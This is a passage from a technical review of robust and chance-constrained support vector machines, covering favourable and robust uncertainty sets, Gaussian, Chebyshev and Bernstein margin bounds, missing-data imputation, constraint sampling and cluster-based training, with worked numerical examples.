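| Parallel to boundary | Line, 50 | 2.86 | 3.13 | 5.65 |
| Parallel to boundary | Line, 100 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 3.78 |
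| Parallel to boundary | Circle, 50 | 4.50 | 4.85 | 6.63 |
| Parallel to boundary | Circle, 100 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 4.29 |

The original result holds, most clearly for the circle. But the ordinary SVM is best in every row where the noise runs along the boundary. Such noise rarely moves a point to the wrong side, so a favourable shift has little to correct.

Yang also added noise to three benchmark data sets and ranked six methods by their error on clean test data, with 1 as the best rank. On the artificial banana data, the favourable method had an average rank of 1.9 when noise pushed points towards the other class, against 3.2 for the ordinary SVM and 5.0 for the robust one. With noise in random directions, the ordinary SVM did best, at 2.4, and the favourable method fell to 4.1. On the thyroid data, the favourable method led clearly only when noise pushed points towards the other class, and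 on the Titanic data it ranked below both the ordinary and robust SVMs whatever the direction of the noise.

The robust SVM looked much better by another measure, the number of test points whose uncertainty ellipsoid extends onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. It ranked ahead of both the ordinary and the favourable methods in eight of the nine combinations of data set and noise direction.

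### Rotated digits

In their second experiment, Bi and Zhang classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They rotated each digit by a random angle of up to 8 degrees in either direction, trained linear classifiers on 100 or 500 digits, and tested them on 2,000 others. With 100 training digits, the average error over 50 trials was 24.35% for the SVM and 23.00% for their method. With 500, the averages were 18.91% and 16.10%.

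These gains say little about the value of modelling the rotations. Bi and Zhang had no separate estimate of the error in each image, so they gave every point the same radius and tuned it, arriving at 1.38 and 1.43. For this experiment they used the convex form, where the constraint with equal radii is

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − rW − ξᵢ.

When rW is below 1, dividing everything by 1 − rW restores the ordinary SVM constraint and raises the cap on the weights from W to W/(1 − rW). With r = 1.38 and W = 0.5, for example, the cap rises to about 1.6. This is the rescaling argument from the previous section with the sign reversed, so equal balls now loosen the limit on the weights instead of tightening it.

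An ordinary SVM with a weaker penalty on its weights can therefore also find every useful boundary that the method can find with equal radii. With the right penalty, it would have matched the 16.10%. Bi and Zhang report the tuned radius but not how they set the baseline's penalty, and the gain may reflect a baseline that was too heavily regularized. A ball also describes rotation poorly, since rotation moves an image along a curve and changes many pixels together. The synthetic results are better evidence for the method because their noise varied between points, and no single rescaling can reproduce radii that vary with the noise.

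### Honest noise and opponents

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) relate the choice between optimism and pessimism to timing. If errors entered the data before training, the analyst acts second and can try to undo them, which motivates minimizing over possible corrections. If the data change after training, the analyst has already committed to a classifier, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst.

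By this reasoning, the favourable constraint suits training data with non-adversarial noise when later inputs will be clean. Yang's results show that the noise should also be strong enough to move points across the boundary, and the digit experiment shows that the radii should differ between points. Otherwise an ordinary SVM is at least as good a choice. The robust constraint suits an opponent who alters inputs after training, and who will choose the harmful direction. The favourable constraint offers no protection against this, because it can accept a training point that is already on the wrong side.

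Choosing between optimism and pessimism is harder when someone has tampered with the training data. The tampering happens before training, which seems to favour optimism. However, *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) says that the protection a related optimistic formulation gives against corrupted data is justified by comparison with established statistical procedures, not derived from first principles. Neither approach fits non-malicious noise that also affects later inputs. For that case, Bi and Zhang suggest that a strict treatment would let the classifier vote over the possible true values of each new input, instead of assuming the best or worst one.

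Norton and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of error, with one set for helpful shifts and another for harmful ones. If both sets are balls, only the difference between their radii matters. With a cube of half-width r for the harmful errors and a ball of radius r for the helpful ones, the net penalty is r(‖w‖₁ − ‖w‖). This is 0.4r for w = (0.6, 0.8) and zero for w = (1, 0), so the combination favours classifiers that use few measurements. Norton and colleagues leave open which pair of sets would deal best with noisy data.

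## Chance constraints on each training point, 2004–2006

The robust and favourable constraints both require a limit on each measurement's error, and few instruments come with one. It is often easier to estimate the spread of the errors and decide how often a constraint may fail. In their 2004 paper on missing data, Bhattacharyya and colleagues assumed Gaussian errors and required each uncertain training point to meet its margin constraint with probability at least 1 − η. In 2006 the same three researchers, publishing as Shivaswamy and colleagues, dropped the Gaussian assumption and allowed any distribution with a known mean and covariance. Both versions lead to the same second-order cone program, but with different values of γ.

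### From a probability to a scale

For a training point with label y, let m = y(w·x̄ + b) be the mean score, counted as positive on the correct side, and let s = √(wᵀΣw) be the standard deviation of the score. The constraint is

Prob{ y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ } ≥ 1 − η.

If x is Gaussian, so is its score, and the probability on the left is Φ((m − 1 + ξ)/s). Because Φ is increasing, the constraint holds exactly when

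m ≥ 1 − ξ + γs, with γ = Φ⁻¹(1 − η).

Now suppose that we know only the mean and covariance, and that the constraint must hold for every distribution that has them. The required score lies d = (m − 1 + ξ)/s standard deviations below the mean. By the one-sided Chebyshev bound behind the MPM, the largest possible probability of missing the requirement is 1/(1 + d²). This is at most η when d² ≥ (1 − η)/η, which gives

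m ≥ 1 − ξ + γs, with γ = √((1 − η)/η).

(If the mean score itself misses the requirement, some distribution fails with certainty, so no η below 1 is achievable.) In both cases, the classifier solves

minimize Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γᵢ√(wᵀΣᵢw), ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖w‖ ≤ W.

For an exactly measured point, Σᵢ is zero and the constraint reduces to the ordinary SVM constraint. The table shows how γ depends on η. In the earlier example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and uncorrelated standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2, s = 0.34 and the constraint requires an extra margin of γs.

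| η | γ, Gaussian | Margin cost | γ, worst distribution | Margin cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 1.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.44 | 3 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.56 | 4.36 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.79 | 9.95 | 3.38 |

A positive point with mean (2, 1.5) has a mean score of 1.4 when b = −1. At η = 0.05, it needs a slack of 0.16 if the errors are Gaussian and 1.08 if they can have any distribution. In the first row, the Gaussian γ is zero, which leaves an ordinary SVM trained on the means. Filling in missing values and then training an SVM is therefore the special case in which the user accepts a 50% chance that a point misses the margin.

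The 2006 paper uses the symbol κ inconsistently. The constraint at the start of the derivation requires success with probability 1 − κ, so κ is a probability of failure. But the formulas for the scale, √(κ/(1 − κ)) and Φ⁻¹(κ), are correct only if κ is the probability of success. For a failure rate of at most 5%, setting κ = 0.05 in these formulas gives 0.23 instead of 4.36 in the general case and −1.64 instead of 1.64 in the Gaussian case. The negative value turns the robust constraint into Bi and Zhang's favourable one.

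Both formulas were already known in optimization. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2021) dates the cone form of the Gaussian constraint to 1963. In *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021), Küçükyavuz and Jiang credit El Ghaoui and colleagues with the formula for known means and covariances, and list two other papers that derived it. Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola applied these results to the individual training points of an SVM.

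The two columns for γ differ greatly because a mean and a covariance constrain the tails only weakly. Knowing slightly more about the distribution closes much of the gap. If the errors are symmetric about their mean, each tail can hold at most half of the 1/d² that the two-sided Chebyshev inequality allows, so γ = 1/√(2η) is enough, or 3.16 at η = 0.05. Küçükyavuz and Jiang survey many families of distributions defined by such additional assumptions. In an electricity-generation problem they describe, assuming a distribution with a single peak consistently lowered the cost of the plan.

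The larger γ of 4.36 also ensures that the worst 5% of scores average at least 1 − ξ, whatever the distribution. This follows from a proof, cited by Küçükyavuz and Jiang, that the chance constraint is equivalent to a constraint on the average of the worst outcomes when only the mean and covariance are known. A Gaussian constraint with γ = 1.64 limits only how often the score falls short. If it is met exactly, the worst 5% of scores average 0.42 standard deviations below 1 − ξ.

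### Noise outside the ellipsoid

A chance constraint has the same effect as a robust constraint over an ellipsoid whose size comes from a probability, because an ellipsoid of scale γ also reduces the margin by γs. Shivaswamy and colleagues show this in the dual problem, where the training algorithm replaces each measured point with the point in its ellipsoid that is hardest to classify.

Despite the equivalence, the ellipsoid can contain the true input with probability far below 1 − η. With Gaussian errors and γ = 1.64, it contains the true input 90% of the time for one measurement, 74% for two, and only about 1% for ten. The margin constraint still holds 95% of the time in all three cases, because it concerns a single direction and most of the inputs outside the ellipsoid are off to the side or on the safe side. An ellipsoid that contained 95% of Gaussian errors in ten measurements would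 need γ = 4.28, and would require 2.6 times as much margin as the chance constraint does.

A user who chooses γ by cross-validation gets the same classifier under either assumption, since the assumption enters the cone program only through γ. The bound on the probability of a violation does depend on the assumption. A γ of 1.64 means at most 5% violations if the errors are Gaussian, and at most 27% if they may have any distribution.

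Violation here means falling short of 1 − ξ, which is not the same as being misclassified. If the slack is below 1, the true input is on the correct side with probability at least 1 − η. Once the slack reaches 1, the constraint no longer limits the probability of misclassification. For example, the point with slack 1.08 has a mean 4.1 standard deviations inside the correct side, but a sufficiently unusual distribution could still put the true input on the wrong side 5.6% of the time.

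The guarantee also applies to each point separately. If 100 points have independent errors and each satisfies its constraint with probability 0.95 (η = 0.05), about five will violate it, and the chance that all 100 constraints hold is 0.6%. A joint chance constraint requires them all to hold together, which is a harder problem that later work took up. Similarly, with more than two classes, Shivaswamy and colleagues give each point one cone constraint for every wrong class, and the allowed failure probabilities add up.

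### Filling in missing values

Both papers applied the method to missing data, where the covariance can be estimated from the other examples. They modeled each class with its own mean μ and covariance Σ, estimated by expectation maximization (EM). EM starts with a guess at μ and Σ, uses them to predict every missing entry from the entries present, recomputes μ and Σ from the completed table, and repeats until the estimates settle.

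Let a mark the available entries of a point and m the missing ones. The predicted values and their covariance are

x̄ₘ = μₘ + ΣₘₐΣₐₐ⁻¹(xₐ − μₐ) and Cₘ = Σₘₘ − ΣₘₐΣₐₐ⁻¹Σₐₘ.

The classifier then uses x̄ₘ as the centre of the point's ellipsoid and Cₘ as its shape, with no uncertainty in the available entries.

Suppose the positive class has mean (2, 1.5), both measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. A positive training point has a first measurement of 2.5, but its second is missing. The first is 0.5 above the class mean, so the best guess for the second is 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the score has mean 2.02 and standard deviation 0.24. At η = 0.05, the point needs no slack if the errors are Gaussian and a slack of 0.03 in the worst case.

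The EM steps outlined in both papers omit the Cₘ term that standard EM adds back when it recomputes the covariance. Filled-in values equal their predictions exactly, so they vary less than real measurements would. Without Cₘ to correct for this, the estimated covariance is too small, and so are the ellipsoids.

During training, the label determines which class's mean and covariance to use, but an incomplete test point has no label. The method therefore fills in the test point twice, once using each class's mean and covariance, and divides each resulting score by its standard deviation. It keeps the score with the larger absolute value and predicts the class from that score's sign.

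For example, suppose the negative class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated measurements with standard deviations of 0.5. If a test point's first measurement is 1, the positive model fills in 0.7 for the second, giving a standardised score of 0.67. The negative model fills in 0, giving a score of −1. The negative model's version is farther from the boundary, so the prediction is negative. Andrzejewski, in a student report on the 2006 paper, pointed out that the chosen version can lie on the opposite side of the boundary from the class used to fill it in. In the example, this happens when the first measurement is 0.5. The score is −1.92 with the positive model and −1.75 with the negative one, so the method keeps the positive model's version and predicts negative. This does no harm here because both versions give the same prediction. But the rule does not compare how likely the observed measurements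 are under each class, which is the usual basis for choosing between two models.

### Three ways to count errors

An incomplete test point has an ellipsoid too, and the hyperplane may cut through it. Shivaswamy and colleagues used three measures of error:

- The actual error uses the prediction rule above and compares the result with the true label.
- The worst-case error counts a point as wrong unless its whole ellipsoid lies on the correct side.
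- The expected error is the fraction of the ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side, which they estimated by drawing points uniformly from the ellipsoid.

The expected error is a probability only if the true input is uniformly distributed over the ellipsoid. For example, if a point's mean is on the correct side of the boundary, one standard deviation away from it, and γ = 1, the ellipsoid just touches the boundary and the expected error is zero, but with Gaussian error the true input would be on the wrong side 16% of the time.

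The worst-case error favours the robust classifier because its constraints are designed to keep whole ellipsoids on the correct side of the hyperplane. The 2004 version of this measure also miscounts some errors. It reverses the predicted label whenever the hyperplane cuts the ellipsoid, on the assumption that the centre was correctly classified. If the centre was on the wrong side, the reversal turns a mistake into a correct answer. The 2006 definition counts every point whose ellipsoid is cut as an error.

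### Tests with deleted measurements

In 2004, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the Gaussian version on the Pima diabetes data (768 people, 8 measurements), heart-disease records (270 people, 13 measurements) and the ionosphere data (351 radar returns, 34 measurements). They deleted half of the measurements from either 50% or 90% of the points, held out a tenth of the data for testing, and averaged over ten random repetitions. They compared the robust classifier with an SVM trained on the filled-in values. The robust classifier almost always did better on the worst-case measure, marginally when half of the points were incomplete and clearly when 90% were. For ordinary error, they report only that its performance did not deteriorate as the required probability rose.

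Shivaswamy and colleagues made a stronger claim based on their 2006 tests. The first task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. They deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image, which made 3s and 8s look much alike, and tried values of γ up to 5. The robust classifier had the lower error by all three measures. They also showed ten digits that it classified correctly and the SVM did not.

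They then used the heart, ionosphere and sonar data, removing half of the measurements from either 50% or 90% of the training points and from every test point. For reference, they also trained and tested an SVM on the complete data. They report that, with a suitable γ, the robust classifier came very close to this reference despite having far less information. Its advantage over the SVM with filled-in values was clearest in the worst-case error.

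The size of these gains is hard to judge. Both papers present the results only as curves of error against γ or the required probability, without a table or any measure of spread. The test sets were also small: a tenth of the heart data is 27 people, so ten repetitions give 270 predictions, and an error rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The phrase "a suitable γ" is also a problem, because the curves show test error. A user would have to choose γ without seeing them, and the lowest error on a noisy curve is usually lower than the error the same γ gives on new data.

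The heart, ionosphere and sonar curves stop at γ = 1.4, which corresponds to η = 0.08 for Gaussian errors and η = 0.34 for the worst distribution. The distribution-free guarantee in these tests therefore never exceeded 66%. The results are evidence that taking the covariance into account can help training, but the tests did not cover the high confidence levels for which a user might want a distribution-free guarantee.

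Andrzejewski also observed that the experiments used only missing measurements, not noisy ones. The entries were deleted at random, which is the easiest kind of missing data to handle. In a hospital, a test result is often missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test, so the missing result is itself information about the patient. The mean and covariance estimated from patients who had the test may not apply to those who did not.

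Later work on missing data partly supports the pattern in these experiments. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) also reports that how missing values are filled in often significantly affects classification, especially when many are missing. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) compared combinations of imputation methods and predictive models on 19 data sets. More accurate imputation mattered less when the predictive model was flexible, and it made only a minor difference on real data with powerful models. It mattered much more when the outcomes were artificial and linear.

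Le Morvan and Varoquaux studied the accuracy of the filled-in values, not whether the classifier should use their covariance. Their findings do not directly contradict the 2006 results, but suggest that the method is most useful when the classifier has to be linear. They also found that adding an indicator of whether each measurement was missing improved predictions, even when the gaps were completely random. An SVM with such indicators is an alternative that takes little computation, but neither the 2004 nor the 2006 paper compared its method with one.

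### Sampling the constraints

Some uncertainty sets have no convenient formula for their worst point. All the slightly rotated, shifted and slanted versions of a handwritten digit form a curved set in the space of pixel values. An earlier method handled such sets by semidefinite programming, but Shivaswamy and colleagues judged it practical only for tens to hundreds of observations. An ellipsoid large enough to contain the set would usually make the classifier too pessimistic. They suggested constraint sampling instead, though they left testing it to future work. The user draws N random points from the set and requires the ordinary SVM constraint at each one:

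y(w·xⱼ + b) ≥ 1 for j = 1, …, N.

This needs only a standard SVM solver. (If the classes overlap, the N copies should share one slack, as a robust constraint does. A standard SVM would give each its own.)

The solution may violate the constraint at points that were not drawn. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, showed that on average it does so at few of them. A sampled constraint is essential if removing it would change the solution. In a convex problem with n variables, at most n constraints are essential. The solution from N draws can violate the constraint from one more draw only if that constraint is essential among all N + 1. Since the draws are interchangeable, the probability of this is at most n/(N + 1). With 10 variables and 199 samples, the average probability of violation is therefore at most 5%.

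An average does not rule out an unlucky sample. To keep the violation below η with confidence 1 − β, Shivaswamy and colleagues give the sufficient number

N ≥ 2[ (n/η) ln(1/η) + (1/η) ln(1/β) + n ].

For 10 variables, a violation of at most 0.05 and a confidence of 0.99, this is 2 × (599.1 + 92.1 + 10), or about 1,400 samples. Campi and Calafiore's *Decision making in an uncertain environment* uses ln(2/η) instead of ln(1/η), which raises the number to 1,680.

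Both numbers are larger than necessary. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), Campi and Garatti proved that the probability of an unlucky sample is at most the probability of getting fewer than n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. By this bound, 371 samples are enough for the same case. For some problems the bound is exact, so no smaller number can work for all convex problems.

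The number of samples still grows in proportion to the number of variables. For the breast cancer profiles with 3,226 genes, the 2006 formula requires about 393,000 samples per tumour, and even the sharper result requires more than 64,000. Shivaswamy and colleagues recognised this as the method's main drawback.

Sampling also gives a weaker guarantee than the robust constraint, since a small part of the set may still violate the margin. Calafiore and Campi give a one-variable example in which the robust solution is 1,000,000 and the chance-constrained solution is 0, because a millionth of the uncertainty set accounts for the whole difference. Since some violation is allowed, the sampling distribution also matters. If the user draws from the actual distribution of the errors, the result satisfies a chance constraint directly, without needing γ, a mean or a covariance. If the user draws uniformly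 from a set of rotations, 5% is a share of that set, not the probability of a future error.

Within these limits, according to Küçükyavuz and Jiang, sampling typically requires many samples and gives overly conservative solutions, because every sampled constraint has to hold. With 1,403 samples and 10 variables, the average violation is at most 0.7%, a seventh of what the user was willing to accept. Calafiore and Campi recommend checking the solution on fresh samples. Estimating its violation to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 of them, but the user only has to score each one and count the failures.

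## Bernstein bounds and larger data sets, 2009–2013

A box constraint uses the range of each measurement but ignores that extreme values are rare and that many measurements seldom reach their extremes together. The Chebyshev constraint uses the mean and covariance but not the range, so it guards against errors larger than the instrument can make. Both therefore require more margin than necessary. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* (Bhadra, Nath and colleagues, 2009) proposed a constraint based on both the range and the mean of each measurement. *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization* (Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues, 2010) developed the idea further and noted that learning algorithms had until then used only Chebyshev's inequality to replace an intractable chance constraint with a convex one.

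Every classifier that satisfies the replacement also satisfies the chance constraint, but the replacement excludes some classifiers that the chance constraint would allow. A good replacement excludes as few of these as possible.

### Deriving the constraint

The method is named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein and works mainly by bounding the average of an exponential. The steps below, written for a single training point, follow the proof in *Uncertain Linear Optimization Problems and Their Robust Counterparts* (2021).

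Suppose that measurement j always lies within hⱼ of its mean x̄ⱼ, and that the errors in different measurements are independent. Let ζⱼ be the error divided by hⱼ, so that ζⱼ lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero. The errors lower the score of a point with label y by

D = −y Σⱼ wⱼhⱼζⱼ.

As before, let m be the mean score, counted as positive on the correct side. The score falls below the required 1 − ξ when D exceeds t = m − 1 + ξ, so we need to find how large t must be to keep the probability of this at most η.

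Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds a positive level c with probability at most its average divided by c. D can be negative, but e^(λD) cannot, and for any λ > 0 it exceeds e^(λt) exactly when D exceeds t. Therefore

Prob{D > t} ≤ e^(−λt) E[e^(λD)],

where E denotes the average. Since D is a sum of independent terms, e^(λD) is a product of independent factors, and its average is the product of their averages. Each of these has the form E[e^(aζ)] for some number a. As a function of a, this average is the moment generating function of ζ.

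The exponential curve bends upward, so between ζ = −1 and ζ = 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends. The average of a straight line depends only on the mean of ζ, which is zero, and this gives

E[e^(aζ)] ≤ (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ)/2 ≤ e^(a²/2).

(Comparing the two power series term by term proves the last step.) Multiplying the bounds for all the measurements gives

Prob{D > t} ≤ exp(−λt + λ²S²/2), with S = √(Σⱼ hⱼ²wⱼ²).

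This holds for every positive λ, so we can use the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, λ = t/S². The bound becomes exp(−t²/(2S²)), which is at most η when t ≥ S√(2 ln(1/η)). The training constraint is therefore

m ≥ 1 − ξ + √(2 ln(1/η)) · √(Σⱼ hⱼ²wⱼ²).

This is a second-order cone constraint, like the earlier ones. At η = 0.05 its scale factor is 2.45, between 1.64 for the Gaussian constraint and 4.36 for the Chebyshev constraint. But this factor multiplies half-widths, which are never smaller than the standard deviations in the other two formulas and are often much larger.

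### What extra knowledge is worth

If the user also knows something about the variance, the bound on each factor can be tighter. Let ν be the smallest number for which

E[e^(aζ)] ≤ e^(ν²a²/2)

for every a and every distribution that fits what the user knows. (This ν is unrelated to the limit on mean error in the robust MPM.) Each hⱼ in the constraint then becomes νⱼhⱼ. The factor is 1 when the user knows only the range and a mean at its centre, and it falls as the standard deviation becomes small relative to the half-width. If q is the ratio of the two, the formula is

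ν² = (1 − q⁴) / (4 ln(1/q)).

For q = 0.5 this gives ν = 0.58. The distribution that determines this value puts a fifth of its probability at one end of the interval and the rest on the other side of the mean, a quarter of a half-width away from it. Further knowledge can rule out such lopsided distributions, but ν can never be smaller than q, because for small a the average depends only on the variance.

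Suppose a classifier uses 100 independent measurements with equal weights of 0.1, so that ‖w‖ = 1. Each measurement has a half-width of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and η is 0.05. The table shows how much margin the user must give up.

| Known about each error | ν | Margin cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | none (box) | 5.0 |
| Range and mean | 1 | 1.22 |
| Range, mean and standard deviation | 0.58 | 0.71 |
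| The same, and symmetric | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| The same, and with a single peak at the mean | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Knowing the mean makes by far the largest difference, because harmful and helpful errors then largely cancel across 100 measurements. If the mean were unknown, every error could always be at the harmful end of its interval, and the box would be the right model.

### Four constraints on the same example

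The next table compares the box with the Chebyshev, Bernstein and Gaussian constraints for the same 100 measurements. The Bernstein column uses the range, mean and standard deviation.

| η | Box | Chebyshev | Bernstein | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 2.49 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 7.90 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

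With these standard deviations, each error has at most a 1/5 probability of being at its harmful limit, so the box's worst case, in which all 100 errors are at their harmful limits, has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁷⁰.

As η falls, the extra margin required by the Chebyshev bound grows roughly as 1/√η. At η = 0.001 it is larger than the box's, so 99.9% protection requires more extra margin than complete protection. The Bernstein bound's extra margin grows only as √log(1/η). Even at η = 10⁻¹² it is 2.16, less than half the box's, although few people would trust a model of measurement error enough to believe a probability that small.

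The Chebyshev constraint is slightly less conservative when η is above about 0.17. At η = 0.05 it is also less conservative than the Bernstein constraint with ν = 1 (1.09 against 1.22), but it requires the standard deviation, which that Bernstein constraint does not. If the user knows only the range and mean, the standard deviation could be as large as 0.5, which would double the Chebyshev figure to 2.18.

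The Gaussian column is probably closest to the margin this example requires, since a sum of 100 independent errors of similar size is nearly normal. However, the Gaussian margin does not guarantee that the chance constraint holds for bounded errors. The Bernstein constraint does, but it requires a margin about 1.7 times as large at η = 0.05.

### When the box is smaller

The Bernstein constraint is also a robust constraint over an ellipsoid, whose half-axis for measurement j is νⱼhⱼ√(2 ln(1/η)). In the example, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 0.71. The ball extends beyond the box along each axis, where the box ends at 0.5, but does not reach the box's corners, which are 5.0 from the centre.

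With only two measurements and equal weights of 0.71 each, the corners are 0.71 from the centre, and the whole box just fits inside the ball. The box then adds 0.707 to the required margin and the Bernstein constraint adds 0.712, so the box is no worse and gives certainty instead of 95% protection. If the classifier uses a single measurement, the box adds only 0.5. A sparse classifier with a handful of genes may therefore gain nothing from the Bernstein bound.

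The user does not have to choose between the two sets, because their intersection gives the same probability guarantee. *Uncertain Linear Optimization Problems and Their Robust Counterparts* proves this by splitting the weight vector into two parts, w = u + v. In the present notation the cost is

the minimum over all such splits of Σⱼ hⱼ|uⱼ| + √(2 ln(1/η)) · √(Σⱼ νⱼ²hⱼ²vⱼ²).

The first term covers every possible error in the u part, and the second covers the v part with probability at least 1 − η. Setting v = 0 gives the box and setting u = 0 gives the Bernstein constraint, so the combination's penalty is never larger than that of either one. The combination helps most when a few weights are much larger than the rest. With one weight of 0.96 and 49 weights of 0.04, the penalty is 1.46 for the box, 0.71 for the Bernstein constraint and 0.62 for the combination.

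As with Gaussian errors, the constraint can hold even when the true input lies outside the set, and here the set may contain none of the possible inputs. Suppose each error is either hⱼ or −hⱼ, with equal probability, so that every possible input is a corner of the box. With ν = 1, η = 0.05 and six or more measurements, all the corners lie outside the ellipsoid and therefore outside the set, but the constraint still holds at least 95% of the time.

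*Uncertain Linear Optimization Problems and Their Robust Counterparts* also measures how conservative the bound still is, using a portfolio problem with 199 risky assets and a bank account that pays 5%. Under the box model, the best choice is to keep all the money in the bank. The combined set, with an allowed risk of 0.5%, gives a target profit of 12.0%. In a simulation of a million outcomes with every return at one end of its range, the profit fell below that target about a tenth as often as allowed. Reducing the set's scale from 3.26 to 2.59 raised the target to 14.7%, and the simulated risk, 0.47%, was still within the limit. A classifier could be tuned in the same way, but the result would depend on the distribution chosen for the simulation, and the bound was meant to avoid that dependence.

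A linear alternative replaces the ellipsoid with a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the scaled errors. It gives the same probability guarantee and needs only a linear program, but it is more conservative. In the portfolio problem, its guaranteed return at that probability was 10.1%.

### New inputs and wider margins

The same inequality also applies after training, when a new input arrives with its own intervals. The natural prediction is the sign of the mean score, and the bound limits the probability that the true input is on the other side of the boundary. For a new input with the same errors as in the 100-measurement example and a mean score of 1, the limit is exp(−1/(2 × 0.29²)), or about 0.3%, compared with 5.9% from Chebyshev's inequality. Prediction is easier here than in the missing-data case, where the method had to fill in each test point once for each class, because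 the intervals come from the measurement and do not depend on the unknown label. Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues also discuss how to classify uncertain test points and how to count errors on them.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues found that their classifiers handled uncertainty better than existing methods and outperformed them "in many cases". They attributed this to wider margins, as Bhadra and colleagues had in 2009. That explanation seems incomplete. On separable data, a less demanding constraint always permits a shorter w and so a wider margin. The ordinary SVM trained on the means has the least demanding constraint, since it makes no allowance for error, so it would perform best if a wide margin were enough.

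Tuning also makes comparisons with the Chebyshev method harder to interpret. When the measurement errors are uncorrelated and q is the same for every measurement, the Bernstein and Chebyshev constraints differ only in scale. Cross-validation then searches the same family of classifiers with either method, as it does with the Gaussian and Chebyshev versions, and only the guarantee differs.

The classifiers differ when q varies. Suppose two measurements both have a standard deviation of 0.25, but one has a half-width of 0.5 and the other 2.5. The second is usually accurate but occasionally far off. For the same weight, the Chebyshev constraint penalizes both equally, while the Bernstein constraint penalizes the second 2.8 times as much as the first. A user who worries about rare large errors may want this larger penalty, but a carelessly wide interval can then exclude a useful measurement from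 the classifier.

### Errors that move together

Bhadra and colleagues' derivation requires the measurement errors within each training point to be independent, although they describe their constraint as assuming nothing beyond the range and mean. Wang and Pardalos call independence a strong assumption. Errors in different training points may depend on each other, because each point has its own constraint.

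Small correlations between errors can invalidate the Bernstein bound when there are many measurements. In the 100-measurement example, independent errors give the score a standard deviation of 0.25, so the Bernstein margin of 0.71 covers 2.8 standard deviations. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 0.83 and the same margin covers only 0.86 standard deviations. For a roughly normal score, the violation probability is then about 19%, instead of the 5% or less that the user asked for. If all the errors are identical and equal to 0.25 or −0.25 with even odds, the violation probability is 50%. The Chebyshev constraint remains valid in both cases if its covariance matrix includes the correlations, but with a correlation of 0.1 the margin it requires rises from 1.09 to 3.60.

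Errors in different features are probably not independent in many of the applications that motivated robust SVMs. A change in lighting brightens or darkens neighbouring pixels together, and a slight rotation moves a whole pen stroke. In gene-expression studies, a problem with one tissue sample or one batch of chips can shift thousands of readings in the same direction.

Derived measurements have the same problem. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) has 30 numbers for each of 569 cases, computed from images of cells drawn from a breast mass. The numbers are the mean, standard error and largest values of ten properties of the cell nuclei, so the data include some of the information about spread that a robust classifier needs. But one property, compactness, is calculated from the perimeter and the area, so a mistake in tracing a nucleus's outline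 affects all three.

The method can sometimes be repaired if the user understands where the correlation comes from. The general theory requires only that the error be a sum of independent sources, and one source may affect many measurements. Suppose a shared calibration error of up to 0.05 is added to all 100 measurements. This is only a tenth of each half-width, but it can change the score by 0.5 because it does not cancel across measurements. Full protection against it raises the allowance for error in the score from 0.71 to 1.21. The allowance is also 1.21 if each measurement's mean is known only to within 0.05, since the classifier must then allow for all the means being wrong in the harmful direction.

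### One constraint for a whole cluster

Chance constraints also offered a way to train on data sets too large for ordinary SVM software. Saketha Nath, Bhattacharyya and Murty (2006), in *Clustering based large margin classification*, grouped the points of each class into clusters and gave each cluster a single constraint. The distribution in each constraint described how training points scatter around their cluster's centre rather than measurement error.

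They assumed that each cluster has the same variance σ² in every direction. BIRCH, a fast clustering algorithm, can supply both the centre μ and the variance. Since the standard deviation of the score is then σ‖w‖, the one-sided Chebyshev bound gives

y(w·μ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + √((1 − η)/η) · σ‖w‖.

This constraint has the same form as the robust constraint for a ball around a training point, but the ball is centred on the cluster's centre and its radius is proportional to the cluster's spread. If a million points fall into 1,000 clusters, the number of constraints drops from a million to 1,000.

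When every cluster contains one point, σ is zero and the method is the ordinary SVM. With one cluster per class, it is close to the 2007 classifier with specified error rates. Using more clusters therefore preserves more detail but makes the method slower.

Chebyshev's inequality is conservative but reasonable here. The Bernstein bound requires measurements to vary independently within a cluster, which is not guaranteed. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the mean and covariance, which can be computed exactly for the training points in a cluster. Using the exact covariance ensures that at least a fraction 1 − η of those points meet the requirement.

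The equal-variance assumption weakens this guarantee for elongated clusters. For example, a cluster in ten dimensions might have variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in each of the other nine. The average variance is 0.625, so at η = 0.05 the constraint adds a margin of 3.45 when ‖w‖ = 1. If w points along the long direction, this margin equals only 1.7 standard deviations, and up to 25% of the points may fall short.

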